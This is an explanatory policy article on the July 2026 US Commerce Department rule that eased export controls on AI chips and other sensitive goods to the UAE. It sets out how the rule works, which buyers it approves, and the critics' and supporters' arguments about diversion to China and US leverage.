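# The July 2026 relaxation of US AI chip export controls on the UAE: the criticisms and the defence

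## What the July 2026 rule changed

The United States restricts foreign sales of the chips that train and run advanced AI systems. Since late 2023 those restrictions have covered the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a wealthy Gulf federation that wants to become one of the world's main locations for AI data centres. On 10 July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, loosened them. It moved the UAE into its most favoured group of countries. It also listed buyers who can receive AI chips in the UAE without a licence: the Emirati government, the Abu Dhabi AI group G42, G42's cloud-computing company Core42, and eight American technology companies.

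The change also covers drones, satellites, military equipment and goods for the oil and nuclear power industries. In the Reuters report *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, Freifeld (2026) described it as a boost to relations with an ally increasingly important to Washington's Iran strategy and a source of revenue for US technology companies. No other Middle Eastern state, including Israel and Saudi Arabia, has the same status as the UAE, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). Critics writing in Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argue that Washington gave away control over computing power and got no clear return. Supporters call the change overdue recognition of a close partner.

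### How US export controls work

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civilian goods, "dual-use" goods with both civil and military applications, and some military items, along with related software and technology. BIS lists sensitive items on the Commerce Control List, with the reasons for controlling each one. Two of those reasons matter for the UAE. Missile-technology controls apply to items that could help build missiles, rockets, drones or other vehicles able to carry weapons of mass destruction (Latham & Watkins, *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE*, 2026). Chemical and biological controls apply to certain chemicals, pathogens, toxins and the equipment for handling them.

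For many of these items, an exporter needs a licence, which is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. Officials review the buyer and the intended use, and BIS can refuse the application or attach conditions. Under a licence exception, the licence requirement remains, but an exporter who meets the published conditions may ship without applying. One of the broadest exceptions is Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which covers many sensitive goods sent to trusted destinations. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) stresses that STA is not a blanket permission, because the parties must follow rules on certification, notification and record-keeping, and the item, buyer and use must all qualify.

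BIS sorts destinations into Country Groups, and a country can belong to several. Group A:5 is the most favoured. The D groups are for countries that raise specific concerns: D:1 for national security, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missiles, and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Before July 2026 the UAE was in Group B, which made it eligible for some licence exceptions, but it was also in D:3 and D:4, which ruled out many of them.

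Part 744 of the EAR also restricts exports based on the buyer or the purpose, wherever the goods go. Since 17 November 2023, for example, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in China, even if it takes delivery in a third country. BIS repeated the point in guidance of 31 May 2026, which Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes as closing an ambiguity. Exporters therefore need a licence to sell these chips to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Dubai, whatever BIS decides about Dubai.

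All of this applies to goods, software and technology that change hands or cross borders. But BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside the EAR (Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). It narrowed that position only in November 2026, four months after it changed the rules for the UAE.

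### Chip licensing for the Gulf, 2023 to 2026

BIS first imposed broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022, targeting China. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened them to stop Chinese buyers from getting the same chips by other routes. The new requirement, in force from 17 November 2023, covered destinations in country groups D:1 and D:4 as well as D:5, unless they also belonged to one of the favoured groups, A:5 and A:6. The UAE was in D:4 because of missile proliferation concerns, and that listing became the legal basis for controlling AI chip exports to it. Removing the UAE from D:4 in 2026 therefore raised a question about chip controls.

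The Biden administration meanwhile encouraged some Gulf AI business. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the administration supported a 2024 partnership between Microsoft and G42 while extending the chip controls. In autumn 2024 BIS also set up a scheme to approve trusted data centres abroad in advance, so that they could receive chips without many separate licences. The scheme, set out in BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), was in that sense a forerunner of the Emirati list, though it applied to data centres in a range of countries and came with added requirements.

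In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips anywhere in the world, with a tiered system of exceptions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's stated aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying buyers who accepted security measures. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. Days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and BIS told its enforcement staff not to enforce it. But the text stayed in the regulations, and BIS later used it.

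President Trump was then about to tour Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* describes the series of large chip deals that followed the announcement. The administration agreed a framework for AI cooperation with the UAE. The plans included a 1-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a 5-gigawatt cluster (data centres are measured by the electricity they draw), and the UAE promised to match what it built at home with investment in American AI infrastructure.

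The 2023 requirement stayed in place after the AI Diffusion Rule was dropped, so every sale of the chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia still needed approval, and approvals "moved slowly", according to Just Security. On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's national AI company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. G42 had earlier sought 100,000 chips a year. Soliman (2026) estimates in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* that a gigawatt of computing takes roughly 500,000 chips. At that rate the full Abu Dhabi cluster would need about 2.5 million, and G42's November approval covered less than 2 per cent of that. Soliman favoured the deal and thought it was important because it set a precedent for licensing a much larger build-out. By July 2026 G42 had received only a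 "first batch" of unstated size.

### What BIS rewrote

BIS gave its reasons for the July rule in the official text, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, published in the Federal Register. It cited decades of cooperation against Iran, the UAE's status as a US Major Defense Partner since 2024, its part in Operation Epic Fury (the 2026 US campaign against Iran), and its own trade controls. BIS issued the rule in final form without a public comment period, which the governing statute allows.

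The first amendment took the UAE out of D:3 and D:4, which made seven licence exceptions available, or more widely available, for items under missile or chemical and biological controls. For example, BIS says an exporter can now use the exception for temporary exports to show a missile-controlled drone at a trade show in the UAE, which it could not do before July. BIS also deliberately dropped special limits on exporting any item intended for Emirati rockets or drones with a range of 300 kilometres or more, and similar limits on Americans helping with such projects. BIS's announcement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), highlights the end of restrictions on support for Emirati drone programmes as a benefit. The underlying licence requirements for missile and chemical items remain, so an exporter still needs either a licence or an applicable exception.

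The second amendment put the UAE into group A:5. For most countries in that group, membership opens STA to buyers generally, but BIS restricted its use for the UAE. An exporter can use STA there only if the ultimate consignee (the party that finally receives the goods) and every end user appear on a new list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR, with approval for STA. Egan, Leiter and colleagues call this A:5 status "with an asterisk" in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*. The goods affected include military items, some satellites and spacecraft, and equipment for semiconductor packaging, oil and gas production, desalination and civil nuclear power.

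BIS had been enforcing its chip licence requirement only for destinations in D:1, D:4 and D:5 outside the favoured groups, and for companies with Chinese or other D:5 parents. Moving the UAE from D:4 to A:5 would therefore have let any Emirati firm without such a parent import Blackwell chips subject only to the rules on end use and end users. BIS prevented this in two ways. For the less powerful of the controlled chips, it rewrote the licensing paragraph to name the UAE. As Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* points out, this preserved the requirement that had applied before. For the most powerful chips, BIS left the text unchanged and announced that it would go on enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement against the UAE, though it had stopped enforcing that requirement as a worldwide rule fourteen months earlier.

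The drafting is awkward. The law firm Covington observes that the exemption for listed buyers, too, appears in the licensing paragraph only for the weaker chips; for the strongest ones, it depends on BIS's explanatory preamble and a cross-reference in the list. In November BIS rescinded the worldwide requirement, so the Emirati licence for the strongest chips has needed another basis since then. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) presents its new chip licences for five other countries as additions to the "current license requirements", which suggests that BIS did not intend to release unlisted Emirati buyers.

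### Who is on the list

UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces, have the widest approval. They can receive AI chips without a licence, and other sensitive goods under STA. BIS excluded state-owned corporations and the agencies' contractors and grantees. Government ownership therefore does not entitle a company to the agencies' approval, which matters in a country where the state owns or backs many of the largest companies.

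G42 and Core42 have approval for chips only, and it lapses on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts or they become American companies. Eight US companies and their subsidiaries have approval for both chips and STA: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI. BIS explained that STA would let them bring in items such as thermal-imaging cameras, which they need to secure data centres.

The list sets no ceiling on the number of chips that any of these buyers may import, which helps to explain why accounts of the rule differ so much in tone. Morgan Lewis advises clients that the rule "does not generally ease exports of advanced computing items to the UAE", while Just Security says G42 is free to buy millions of chips. Morgan Lewis is right about the country as a whole, since exports to anyone off the list still need a licence. But the list includes G42, the Emirati company that had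 been asking for the most chips, and the American firms most likely to build large data centres there. Exports to these companies no longer need a licence, so BIS can no longer use the application stage to attach security conditions or set a quantity. Part 744 still applies to them, and being on the list does not permit a sale to a buyer with a Chinese parent, or a sale of chips that the exporter knows will be used to train AI models for Chinese military intelligence.

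BIS estimates that the rule will reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year, saving exporters 25 hours and $950. That estimate covers the whole rule, including drones and satellites. The number of applications also doesn't show how many chips are affected, because a single approval can cover tens of thousands, as the one in November 2025 did.

The list also affects investment into the United States. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens foreign purchases of American businesses, requires a filing for some deals that involve sensitive technology, but waives it if the investor could have received that technology under STA. Egan and colleagues expect companies that join the list to face fewer mandatory filings. Morgan Lewis's narrower reading fits the text better, because G42 and Core42 lack STA approval, so the Emirati government is the only Emirati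 investor to gain for now.

### Applying for a place, and the promise to MGX

Other companies operating in the UAE, including American ones, can ask BIS to add them to the list by requesting an advisory opinion, which is normally used to ask the bureau how its rules apply. They can seek approval for chips, for STA or for both. BIS has committed to judging each request on US national security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's ability to comply with export rules and its record of doing so.

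The Secretary of Commerce makes the decision within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to notify the company and, if it is approved, to start adding it to the list. The rule gives the Defense Department no part in the procedure. BIS did not specify what an application must contain. Latham & Watkins suggest that companies describe the intended use and send documents on their compliance programme and organisational structure, but note that nobody yet knows how the process will run. Approval gives a company much more than a licence would, because it permits every later shipment within the scope of the approval.

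BIS left MGX, Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI investment company, off the list, but wrote in the preamble that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers bound for the UAE. These exports still need a licence, but BIS is now more likely to grant one. BIS gave no reason for singling out MGX, whose dealings with the Trump family's cryptocurrency company have been controversial.

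### One shipment, five buyers

Suppose five customers in Abu Dhabi each place the same order for Blackwell servers with an American supplier, and each would receive the servers itself and be their only user.

| Buyer | Before 10 July 2026 | From 10 July 2026 | Other sensitive goods under STA |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Emirati ministry | Licence needed | No licence | Yes |
| G42 | Licence needed | No licence, until April 2027 | No |
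| A Microsoft subsidiary | Licence needed | No licence | Yes |
| MGX | Licence needed | Licence needed, favourable review promised | No |
| An unlisted Emirati firm | Licence needed | Licence needed, or a successful request to join the list | No |

Before July 2026, the destination determined whether a chip export needed a licence. Suppliers selling to Microsoft in the UAE therefore still had to apply, though BIS might have been more willing to approve those sales because Microsoft is an American company. BIS had given G42 permission in November 2025, so shipments within the 35,000-chip limit could go ahead on the terms BIS had set. Anything beyond that limit required a new application.

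After July, whether a supplier needs a licence depends on who the buyer is, and small changes to the facts can reverse the answer. If the ministry lets a state-owned company use its servers, that company becomes an unapproved end user and the supplier needs a licence. If G42 orders thermal cameras to guard the building, its approval for chips does not cover them, so the supplier must find another exception or apply for a licence. Microsoft's subsidiary could receive the same cameras under STA.

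The exemption for chips depends on who finally receives and uses the servers, and does not mention who pays for them. MGX could therefore apparently finance servers for G42 to receive and use without the supplier needing a licence, although MGX would need one to receive the same servers itself. An unlisted Emirati-owned company can apply for a single licence or seek a place on the list. An unlisted subsidiary of a Chinese company would need a licence because of both its location and its Chinese parent, and a place on the list would remove only the location requirement.

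## The critics' case: control over computing power given away for little

Within weeks of the July rule's release, Andrew Leber, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy published the fullest criticism of it in Just Security, an online journal on law and national security. Leber is a political scientist at Tulane University who studies the Gulf monarchies. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy work on technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. Phillips-Robins, who was an adviser at the Commerce Department under President Biden, had warned in Foreign Policy in May 2025 that unlimited chip exports would leave the technology at the mercy of autocratic governments with growing ties to China.

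Much of the article is about the troubles of the Gulf's AI plans, including slow licensing and war damage. The argument about American interests is spread through it and comes out most plainly near the end. Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. Control over computing power is a strategic asset.
2. Export licensing let Washington see where advanced chips were going and gave it something to bargain with.
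3. The July rule ended licensing for the most important Emirati buyers.
4. The UAE made no visible security concession in return.
5. The United States therefore lost more than it gained.

### What each step rests on

The critics' argument starts with a forecast that control over "compute" (computing power) "may prove" to be among America's most valuable geopolitical assets. They don't argue the point at length. *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, gives a reason for caution. A state can seize control of the oil supply at certain places, but computing depends on chips, software, energy and data centres together, so pressure on any one of them is more limited and conditional than an oil embargo. This matters less in the Emirati case, because the UAE has abundant energy and money but lacks chips,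 which American companies design.

The evidence for the second step is better. The November 2025 approval for G42 came with security and reporting requirements. According to press reports, the department also held back sales until the UAE fulfilled its investment pledges. If those reports are right, Washington did use its bargaining power, but partly to get money.

An earlier episode supports the security argument more directly. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China Should Throw Sand* (2025), the Biden administration stopped Microsoft from investing in G42 until the Emirati company made several promises, including one to remove equipment made by the Chinese firm Huawei. *The UAE Deal That Could Reshape the AI Race* (2026), from the unsigned newsletter The Bismarck Cables, attributes G42's decision to give up Chinese hardware, staff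 and shareholdings to the pressure of the controls, and concludes, "Removing the controls removes the leverage." In the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, Mattone's *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (2026) dates the dismantling and the share sales from 2024, which fits this account because Microsoft put about $1.5 billion into G42 that year. But G42 wanted Microsoft's money and partnership as well as the chips, so the controls may not have been the only reason for its decision.

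The critics can cite the rule itself for the third step of their argument. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the administration would no longer have room for internal debate about companies like G42. Each licence application had given officials with doubts a chance to object. The critics also say that the change removes limits on Chinese customers' remote use of Emirati data centres, because those limits were conditions of the export licences. That claim is harder to check because BIS does not publish the licences.

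The fourth step in the critics' argument relies on the absence of public evidence, so a private undertaking by the UAE would undermine it. The critics word it carefully, writing that the UAE "appears" to have made no new security commitments and offered no "visible" concessions over China or Russia. Two senior Democrats on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, evidently had not seen a private undertaking either. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 19 August, they asked for the text of any agreement with the UAE on export controls or diversion (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026).

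The article leaves out one relevant announcement. The National (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported that G42 said in February 2026 it intended to develop an "enhanced assurance framework" for protecting American chips in its data centres. This was a company's statement of intent, made more than four months before the rule, and it does little to answer a complaint about what the Emirati government promised in exchange.

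Most of the harms in the critics' conclusion have yet to happen. The critics expect easier Chinese access to American chips and more Emirati influence over US AI policy. They think it may become harder to protect model weights (the files that contain a trained AI system) from theft, because the US government will have less legal authority and will know less about what happens in the Gulf. They also expect Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to ask for the same treatment. If those countries get it, many more places will have access to sensitive American technology.

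The critics see clearer motives for the relaxation than gains from it. They think officials wanted to revive stalled investments and reward a supporter in the Iran war, and they add that the Trump family's business ties to G42's chairman may have helped. Their argument doesn't depend on those ties, since a bargain can be bad even if everyone involved acted honestly.

### What the authors concede

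The authors accept that there is still a case for AI ties with the Gulf, which has cheap energy and governments likely to keep investing in AI. They also acknowledge that officials may hope to strengthen American influence over a "key swing state" while other partnerships in the region, above all with Israel, are under strain. They report an Emirati promise to turn G42 into an American company with mostly American owners, and agree this would give Washington more oversight of it.

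The critics also doubt that the UAE can make full use of what it has received. G42 has less talent and capacity than the big American cloud companies, the war is slowing construction, and Emirati money is going abroad too. MGX, for instance, has increased its investment in a Paris data centre built around the French AI company Mistral. If the critics are right, the UAE will import fewer chips in the near term than the rule allows, and the dangers they describe will be smaller or will arrive later.

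The critics write that the administration "has handed away" control over compute, but this is in tension with their last concession, that the decision may be vulnerable if relationships in the region shift or the leadership in Washington changes. BIS added the buyers to the approved-entity list by rule and could remove them the same way, so the United States can still stop future shipments. But it cannot easily recover chips already running in Abu Dhabi. How much control it permanently loses therefore depends on how many chips arrive before any reversal.

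### The article's wording and the rule's text

The authors say the rule gives the Emirati government and G42 "near-unfettered access to the most advanced U.S. AI technology". That is close to right about how many chips these buyers can order, because the rule has no cap and they no longer need licences. It is less accurate about the conditions, because the limits on end users and the Part 744 restrictions still apply, and G42's approval covers only chips.

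Elsewhere Just Security extends the claim from these buyers to the whole country, writing that Washington lifted restrictions on "the UAE's ability to purchase AI chips" and that "State-backed Emirati companies like G42" can now buy millions of them. But G42 and Core42 are the only Emirati companies on the list. Latham & Watkins likewise tell clients that the rule's practical benefit depends on the item, the end user and the end use.

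These critics also say that such companies can build enormous data centres "at home and abroad". But the list covers only chips sent to or within the UAE. If G42 builds in another country, its supplier may need a licence under the US rules for that country.

More seriously, the article omits the April 2027 deadline for G42 and Core42. It presents G42's change of ownership as something Emirati officials have reportedly promised, but BIS wrote a version of that promise into the Federal Register text. If the two companies have not become US companies by the deadline, they must apply to keep their places. The deadline was public from 10 July, when BIS released the rule, and Mattone reported it on 16 July.

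The deadline weakens the claim that Washington asked for "so little in return". G42's approval seems to rest on a promise the company has yet to keep, and American officials can reconsider it at the deadline. But the condition concerns who owns G42. It does not require the company to turn away Chinese customers or guard its data centres in any particular way, and G42 can import as many chips as it can buy before the deadline. The Emirati government's own approval has no end date.

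These corrections narrow the critics' argument. Washington gave up its power to approve or refuse individual chip sales to the Emirati government and, at least until April 2027, to the country's leading AI company. It has not shown publicly what security it obtained in exchange. That criticism is still substantial, but it does not show that the United States has abandoned control over computing power in the UAE.

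### Other objections to the rule

Some critics worry as much about the supply of chips in the United States as about Chinese access to them. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who served in both the Trump and Biden administrations, warned on the day BIS announced the rule that the UAE would become one of the world's most important computing hubs "but also a backdoor for China" (Eastland and King, *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales*). He thought the worst effect would be on the United States, where AI chips were already extremely scarce and sales to the Gulf would slow data centre construction.

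The Bismarck Cables puts Nvidia's backlog of Blackwell orders at about 3.6 million chips, and argues that a buyer with a state's wealth would push others back in the queue. G42's 35,000 chips from November 2025 equal about 1 per cent of that backlog. The full Abu Dhabi campus, at 2.5 million chips, would equal about 70 per cent, though it will take years to build and American companies will use part of it. If construction stalls, the campus will take few chips away from American buyers, and the critics disagree about how fast it will be built. McGuire expects the UAE to become a giant of AI computing, while Leber and his co-authors doubt that it can do so soon. BIS asserted in the Federal Register that the exemptions would not compromise "U.S. digital infrastructure buildout", but gave no figures.

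In Congress, Democrats focused on what the administration had not explained. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called on Lutnick and the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, to appear before the committee, citing reported concerns that sensitive technology was reaching China. Kamlager-Dove and Meeks asked which specific changes in Emirati conduct had persuaded the Commerce Department that the risk was gone. They also asked whether the Departments of State, Energy and Defense had approved the relaxation.

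Their letter wrongly describes the UAE's former groups, D:3 and D:4, as subject to US arms embargoes, which apply to group D:5. Its complaint that the department gave no justification is also too strong, because BIS cited the UAE's own trade controls and the presence of an American export control officer in the country. But in explaining why the UAE deserved better treatment, BIS named Iran and its allies as the shared adversaries and did not mention China. It also offered no evidence about G42. Freifeld notes that the UAE is the only member of group A:5 outside the multilateral export control regimes, through which governments coordinate their restrictions on sensitive goods.

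Critics also worry about enforcement. The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) reported the exemption for G42 alongside the BIS chief's own statement that the agency's enforcement arm lacked staff. The Center for European Policy Analysis had raised the same problem about the May 2025 chip deals, describing the agency as "understaffed, underfunded, and poorly equipped". The shortage matters more under the July rule because licensing gave BIS a chance to examine a sale before the chips left, whereas for listed buyers it now has to find violations afterwards.

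Elizabeth Dent, a specialist on US policy in the Gulf, wrote The Washington Institute's *The Gulf Is America’s Next AI Security Test* in November 2026, after BIS had tightened its rules on remote access. She argues that G42's public break with China is not enough and that American officials need independent verification of the company's operations, ownership and partnerships. She also points out that China could gain access through a trusted partner without that partner's knowledge. This is harder for the rule's defenders to answer than an accusation of Emirati bad faith, because a loyal ally could still have a badly protected data centre.

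Critics had been asking for concessions since before the rule. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that, according to US intelligence gathered in 2022, G42 had passed technology to Huawei that improved Chinese missiles. FDD then urged the administration to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE. G42 called the allegation false and defamatory. In November Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, attacked the approval of Blackwell sales to Emirati and Saudi firms "without guardrails or meaningful concessions" (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025).

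In an earlier letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP had spelled out what such concessions might be. It said that countries benefiting from American AI "must choose sides", refuse to host Chinese bases and adopt export controls equivalent to US controls. It also recommended barring Emirati sovereign wealth funds and private investors from putting money into Chinese AI. The July rule praises the UAE's export controls, but it makes no approval conditional on any of these steps.

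## The supporters' case: a trusted partner treated as one

Supporters of the July rule think the UAE had already earned better treatment, so Washington didn't need a new concession from it. Jawaher AlMheiri, the Emirati commercial attaché in Washington, said at a lunch on 29 July that the new status "did not come overnight" and grew out of years of trust, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Commercial Attaché Discusses A:5 Designation* (2026). The council, which hosted the lunch, promotes business between the two countries. Many of the rule's other public defenders work for one of the two governments or for a company that gains from the change.

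### The Commerce Department's reasons

BIS's case starts with the two countries' defence ties. In September 2024 the Biden administration named the UAE a Major Defense Partner, a status only India shares. The two governments also reached an agreement to help their armed forces work together and to expand the arms trade. Al Otaiba (2026), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba*, cites the designation as proof of "the depth of trust" between the countries, though as the UAE's ambassador in Washington he was welcoming a decision that favoured his own government. The designation did show that administrations of both parties valued the UAE as a military partner. But it did not automatically change the UAE's export status, and BIS kept the country in the missile and chemical groups for almost two more years.

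BIS also pointed to Operation Epic Fury, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. In the Federal Register it credited the UAE with "a key role" in advancing American interests during the campaign, but did not describe that role. The UAE's losses are better documented. A text in the Senate record for May, reproduced by Congress.wiki (2026), lists the UAE among five countries that had endured hundreds of Iranian missile and drone strikes, with deaths among civilians or soldiers. This is good evidence that the UAE would accept losses for siding with Washington against Iran, but much weaker evidence about how Emirati companies deal with Chinese customers.

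BIS expects that easier access to sensitive goods will "better equip the UAE defense establishment" to serve American interests in the region. That is a reason to relax controls on drone parts and military equipment for the Emirati armed forces, but it doesn't explain why G42 should get AI chips without a licence.

For the chips, BIS relied more on the UAE's own export controls. It called the country "a regional leader" in controlling trade in sensitive goods, and said its staff work with Emirati authorities to keep illicit buyers from exploiting the country's ports and transport links. BIS gave no figures for inspections, seizures or prosecutions. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs presents all of these reasons as the agency's own account.

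The State Department had offered some support for that account in the spring. After a meeting with Emirati officials on 26 March, it acknowledged progress on G42's compliance system and promised continued access to American AI chips "with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). American officials were still tying access to compliance, however, and licences then gave them a way to enforce it.

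BIS's remaining reasons were commercial. It described the UAE as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and a source of more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States, and its press release added that the UAE had reaffirmed a promise of matching investments. Al Otaiba put the US trade surplus with the UAE at $23.8 billion, the fourth largest the United States has with any country. *Ambassador Al Otaiba on the UAE's Landmark US Export Control Upgrade* (2026), published on the promotional site UAE Perspectives, reports that trade between the two countries reached $39 billion in 2025, up 13 per cent in a year. These figures show that the relationship is valuable to both sides, but not that the old controls were holding trade back, since trade reached this size under them.

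### A partner on the wrong list

Lawyers who advise exporters make a simpler argument for the change. Arnold & Porter's *Moving up the Country Ladder* (2026) says the old classification "sent a mixed signal" because Washington treated a close security partner, on paper, "like a serious diversion risk". Some of the firm's clients may do more business in the UAE under the new rule, but US policy was inconsistent. In March 2026 the administration notified Congress of a plan to sell the UAE 400 advanced air-to-air missiles and related equipment for $1.22 billion, according to PRIA (2026), a service that summarises federal notices. At the time, BIS still listed the UAE as a missile-proliferation concern.

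However, a close partner can still be a diversion risk. Smugglers can use the same ports, airports and trading firms that make the UAE useful to American exporters, as BIS acknowledged when it wrote about illicit networks. BIS also still vets buyers in the UAE by name, so the slogan "a trusted partner treated as one" describes the Emirati government's position much better than an ordinary Emirati company's.

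### Spreading American technology

The administration's allies also argue that the United States gains when other countries build on its technology. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency at the time, complained in July 2025 that the Biden administration's controls had hurt friendly countries. Washington already had one hostile state on the Persian Gulf, he said, and asked, "Do we have to alienate everybody?" (Combs, *'Do we have to alienate everybody?'*, The National). By March 2026 Sacks, defending the policy of the administration he served, was describing the decision to let the UAE buy advanced chips as a turning point in making American technology a dominant standard (Combs, 2026, *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*).

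At a dinner in Washington on 1 June, David Scott, the chief strategy and safety officer of MGX, argued that a country wins the AI race when its technology spreads so widely that everyone already uses it, and that "network effects and stickiness" then keep it dominant. The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership* (2026) records the remark. Engineers who learn to program Nvidia's chips write software for them, and customers build products on that software. Moving to another supplier then means rewriting the software and retraining the staff. If Huawei equips a country first, customers there would have to do the same to switch to an American supplier. MGX had a direct interest in the argument, since BIS promised it favourable treatment less than six weeks later.

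Mohammed Soliman, who writes for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, sees a further benefit in the Gulf's computing power, which adds to the total available to American companies and which they could use to serve customers in Asia and Africa. He thinks the United States must build more capacity abroad to stay ahead of China, and that clear rules for doing so would encourage developing countries to choose American suppliers over Chinese ones. When the Commerce Department approved the first 35,000 chips for G42 in November 2025, its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* predicted that the sales would promote "continued American AI dominance".

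These arguments support selling chips to the UAE, but it is less clear that they support selling them without licences, because licensed sales also spread American technology. When Sacks celebrated the new standard in March 2026, suppliers still needed a licence for every advanced chip they sent to the country. Supporters therefore need to show that licensing was driving customers away, or was about to.

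Soliman comes closest to showing it. An AI chip is among the best on the market only briefly, so a long wait for approval reduces what a data centre can earn. But he was writing in January, six months before the rule, and he wanted the Commerce Department to publish the security requirements it had imposed on G42 and set a timetable for deliveries. BIS instead ended the need for a licence, and it has not published the security requirements.

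Pablo Chavez, in his October 2025 study for CSET, also supported large chip sales to the Gulf on the condition that Washington keep some control over them. He expected the Gulf deals to open markets for American companies and to align the region's digital infrastructure with the United States instead of China. But he warned, as the critics in Just Security would agree, that without effective oversight and continuing American leverage the projects could end up "technically American, but strategically unaligned".

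### Are fears of diversion exaggerated?

Supporters also think the danger of chips reaching China is overblown. Sacks compared AI servers to mainframe computers, which are hard to smuggle and easy for inspectors to count. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science and technology office, made the same point in August 2025 about racks that weigh tonnes. They are right that a Blackwell rack can't be carried out of a data centre unnoticed, but a company willing to break the law can ship one as ordinary freight. In March 2026 the Justice Department indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others, alleging a scheme that sent "massive quantities" of servers to China. A Chinese customer can also rent a server over a network, whatever its size.

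Sacks's newest argument cited the war. He called the diversion fears "bogus" and argued that Iran would not be bombing the UAE's data centres if they served China. The attacks are weak evidence against diversion. The facilities that went out of service in the UAE in early March included Amazon's, and Iran had reason to attack an American company in a hostile country whoever its customers were. Iran also had no obvious way of knowing whether some of those customers were Chinese. The attacks support the claim that the UAE is on the American side in the war, but they can't show who uses its computers.

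### The reply from Core42 and G42

Talal Al Kaissi has been the rule's most prominent corporate defender. He is chief executive of Core42 and head of global affairs at G42, according to the speaker list for the Aspen Security Forum's *Agents of Change* session, so he works for both of the Emirati companies that BIS approved. He spoke at that session in July alongside Timothy Haugh, a former director of the National Security Agency. On 19 July, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reported Core42's view that the change would improve security, and Al Kaissi's objection to commentary he considered "inaccurate". Just Security had not yet published its article, so he was answering earlier critics.

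At the June dinner Al Kaissi had stressed the need for a "verified and viable trusted control regime", covering export controls, cybersecurity and the physical protection of equipment. Outsiders could hold his companies to that standard, but G42's statement on the rule gives them few details to check. In it, G42 credits "years of constructive engagement across multiple U.S. administrations" and promises "rigorous safeguards" without naming any.

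The claim that the relaxation improves security is surprising, since the relaxation ended the need for the licences through which BIS had imposed conditions on G42. The April 2027 deadline offers some support for the claim. If the two companies have to reapply then, BIS will look at their compliance record, which gives them a reason to comply until then, although BIS could have had the same influence by keeping the licences.

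### Would the UAE turn to China?

Much of the supporters' case depends on the prediction that a partner refused American chips will buy Chinese ones. The worry has some basis. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the UAE as a test of how to deal with ambitious countries that want good relations with both the United States and China. G42 used Huawei equipment for years while the Emirati armed forces bought American weapons.

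A wholesale switch to Huawei chips is hard to imagine. Under a preliminary agreement in 2025, the UAE could reportedly import up to 500,000 Blackwell chips a year. According to CSET, 400,000 of these would go to American companies operating in the country and 100,000 to G42. Microsoft and Oracle were not going to fill their Emirati data centres with Huawei processors, so the threat of a switch applies mainly to G42's fifth.

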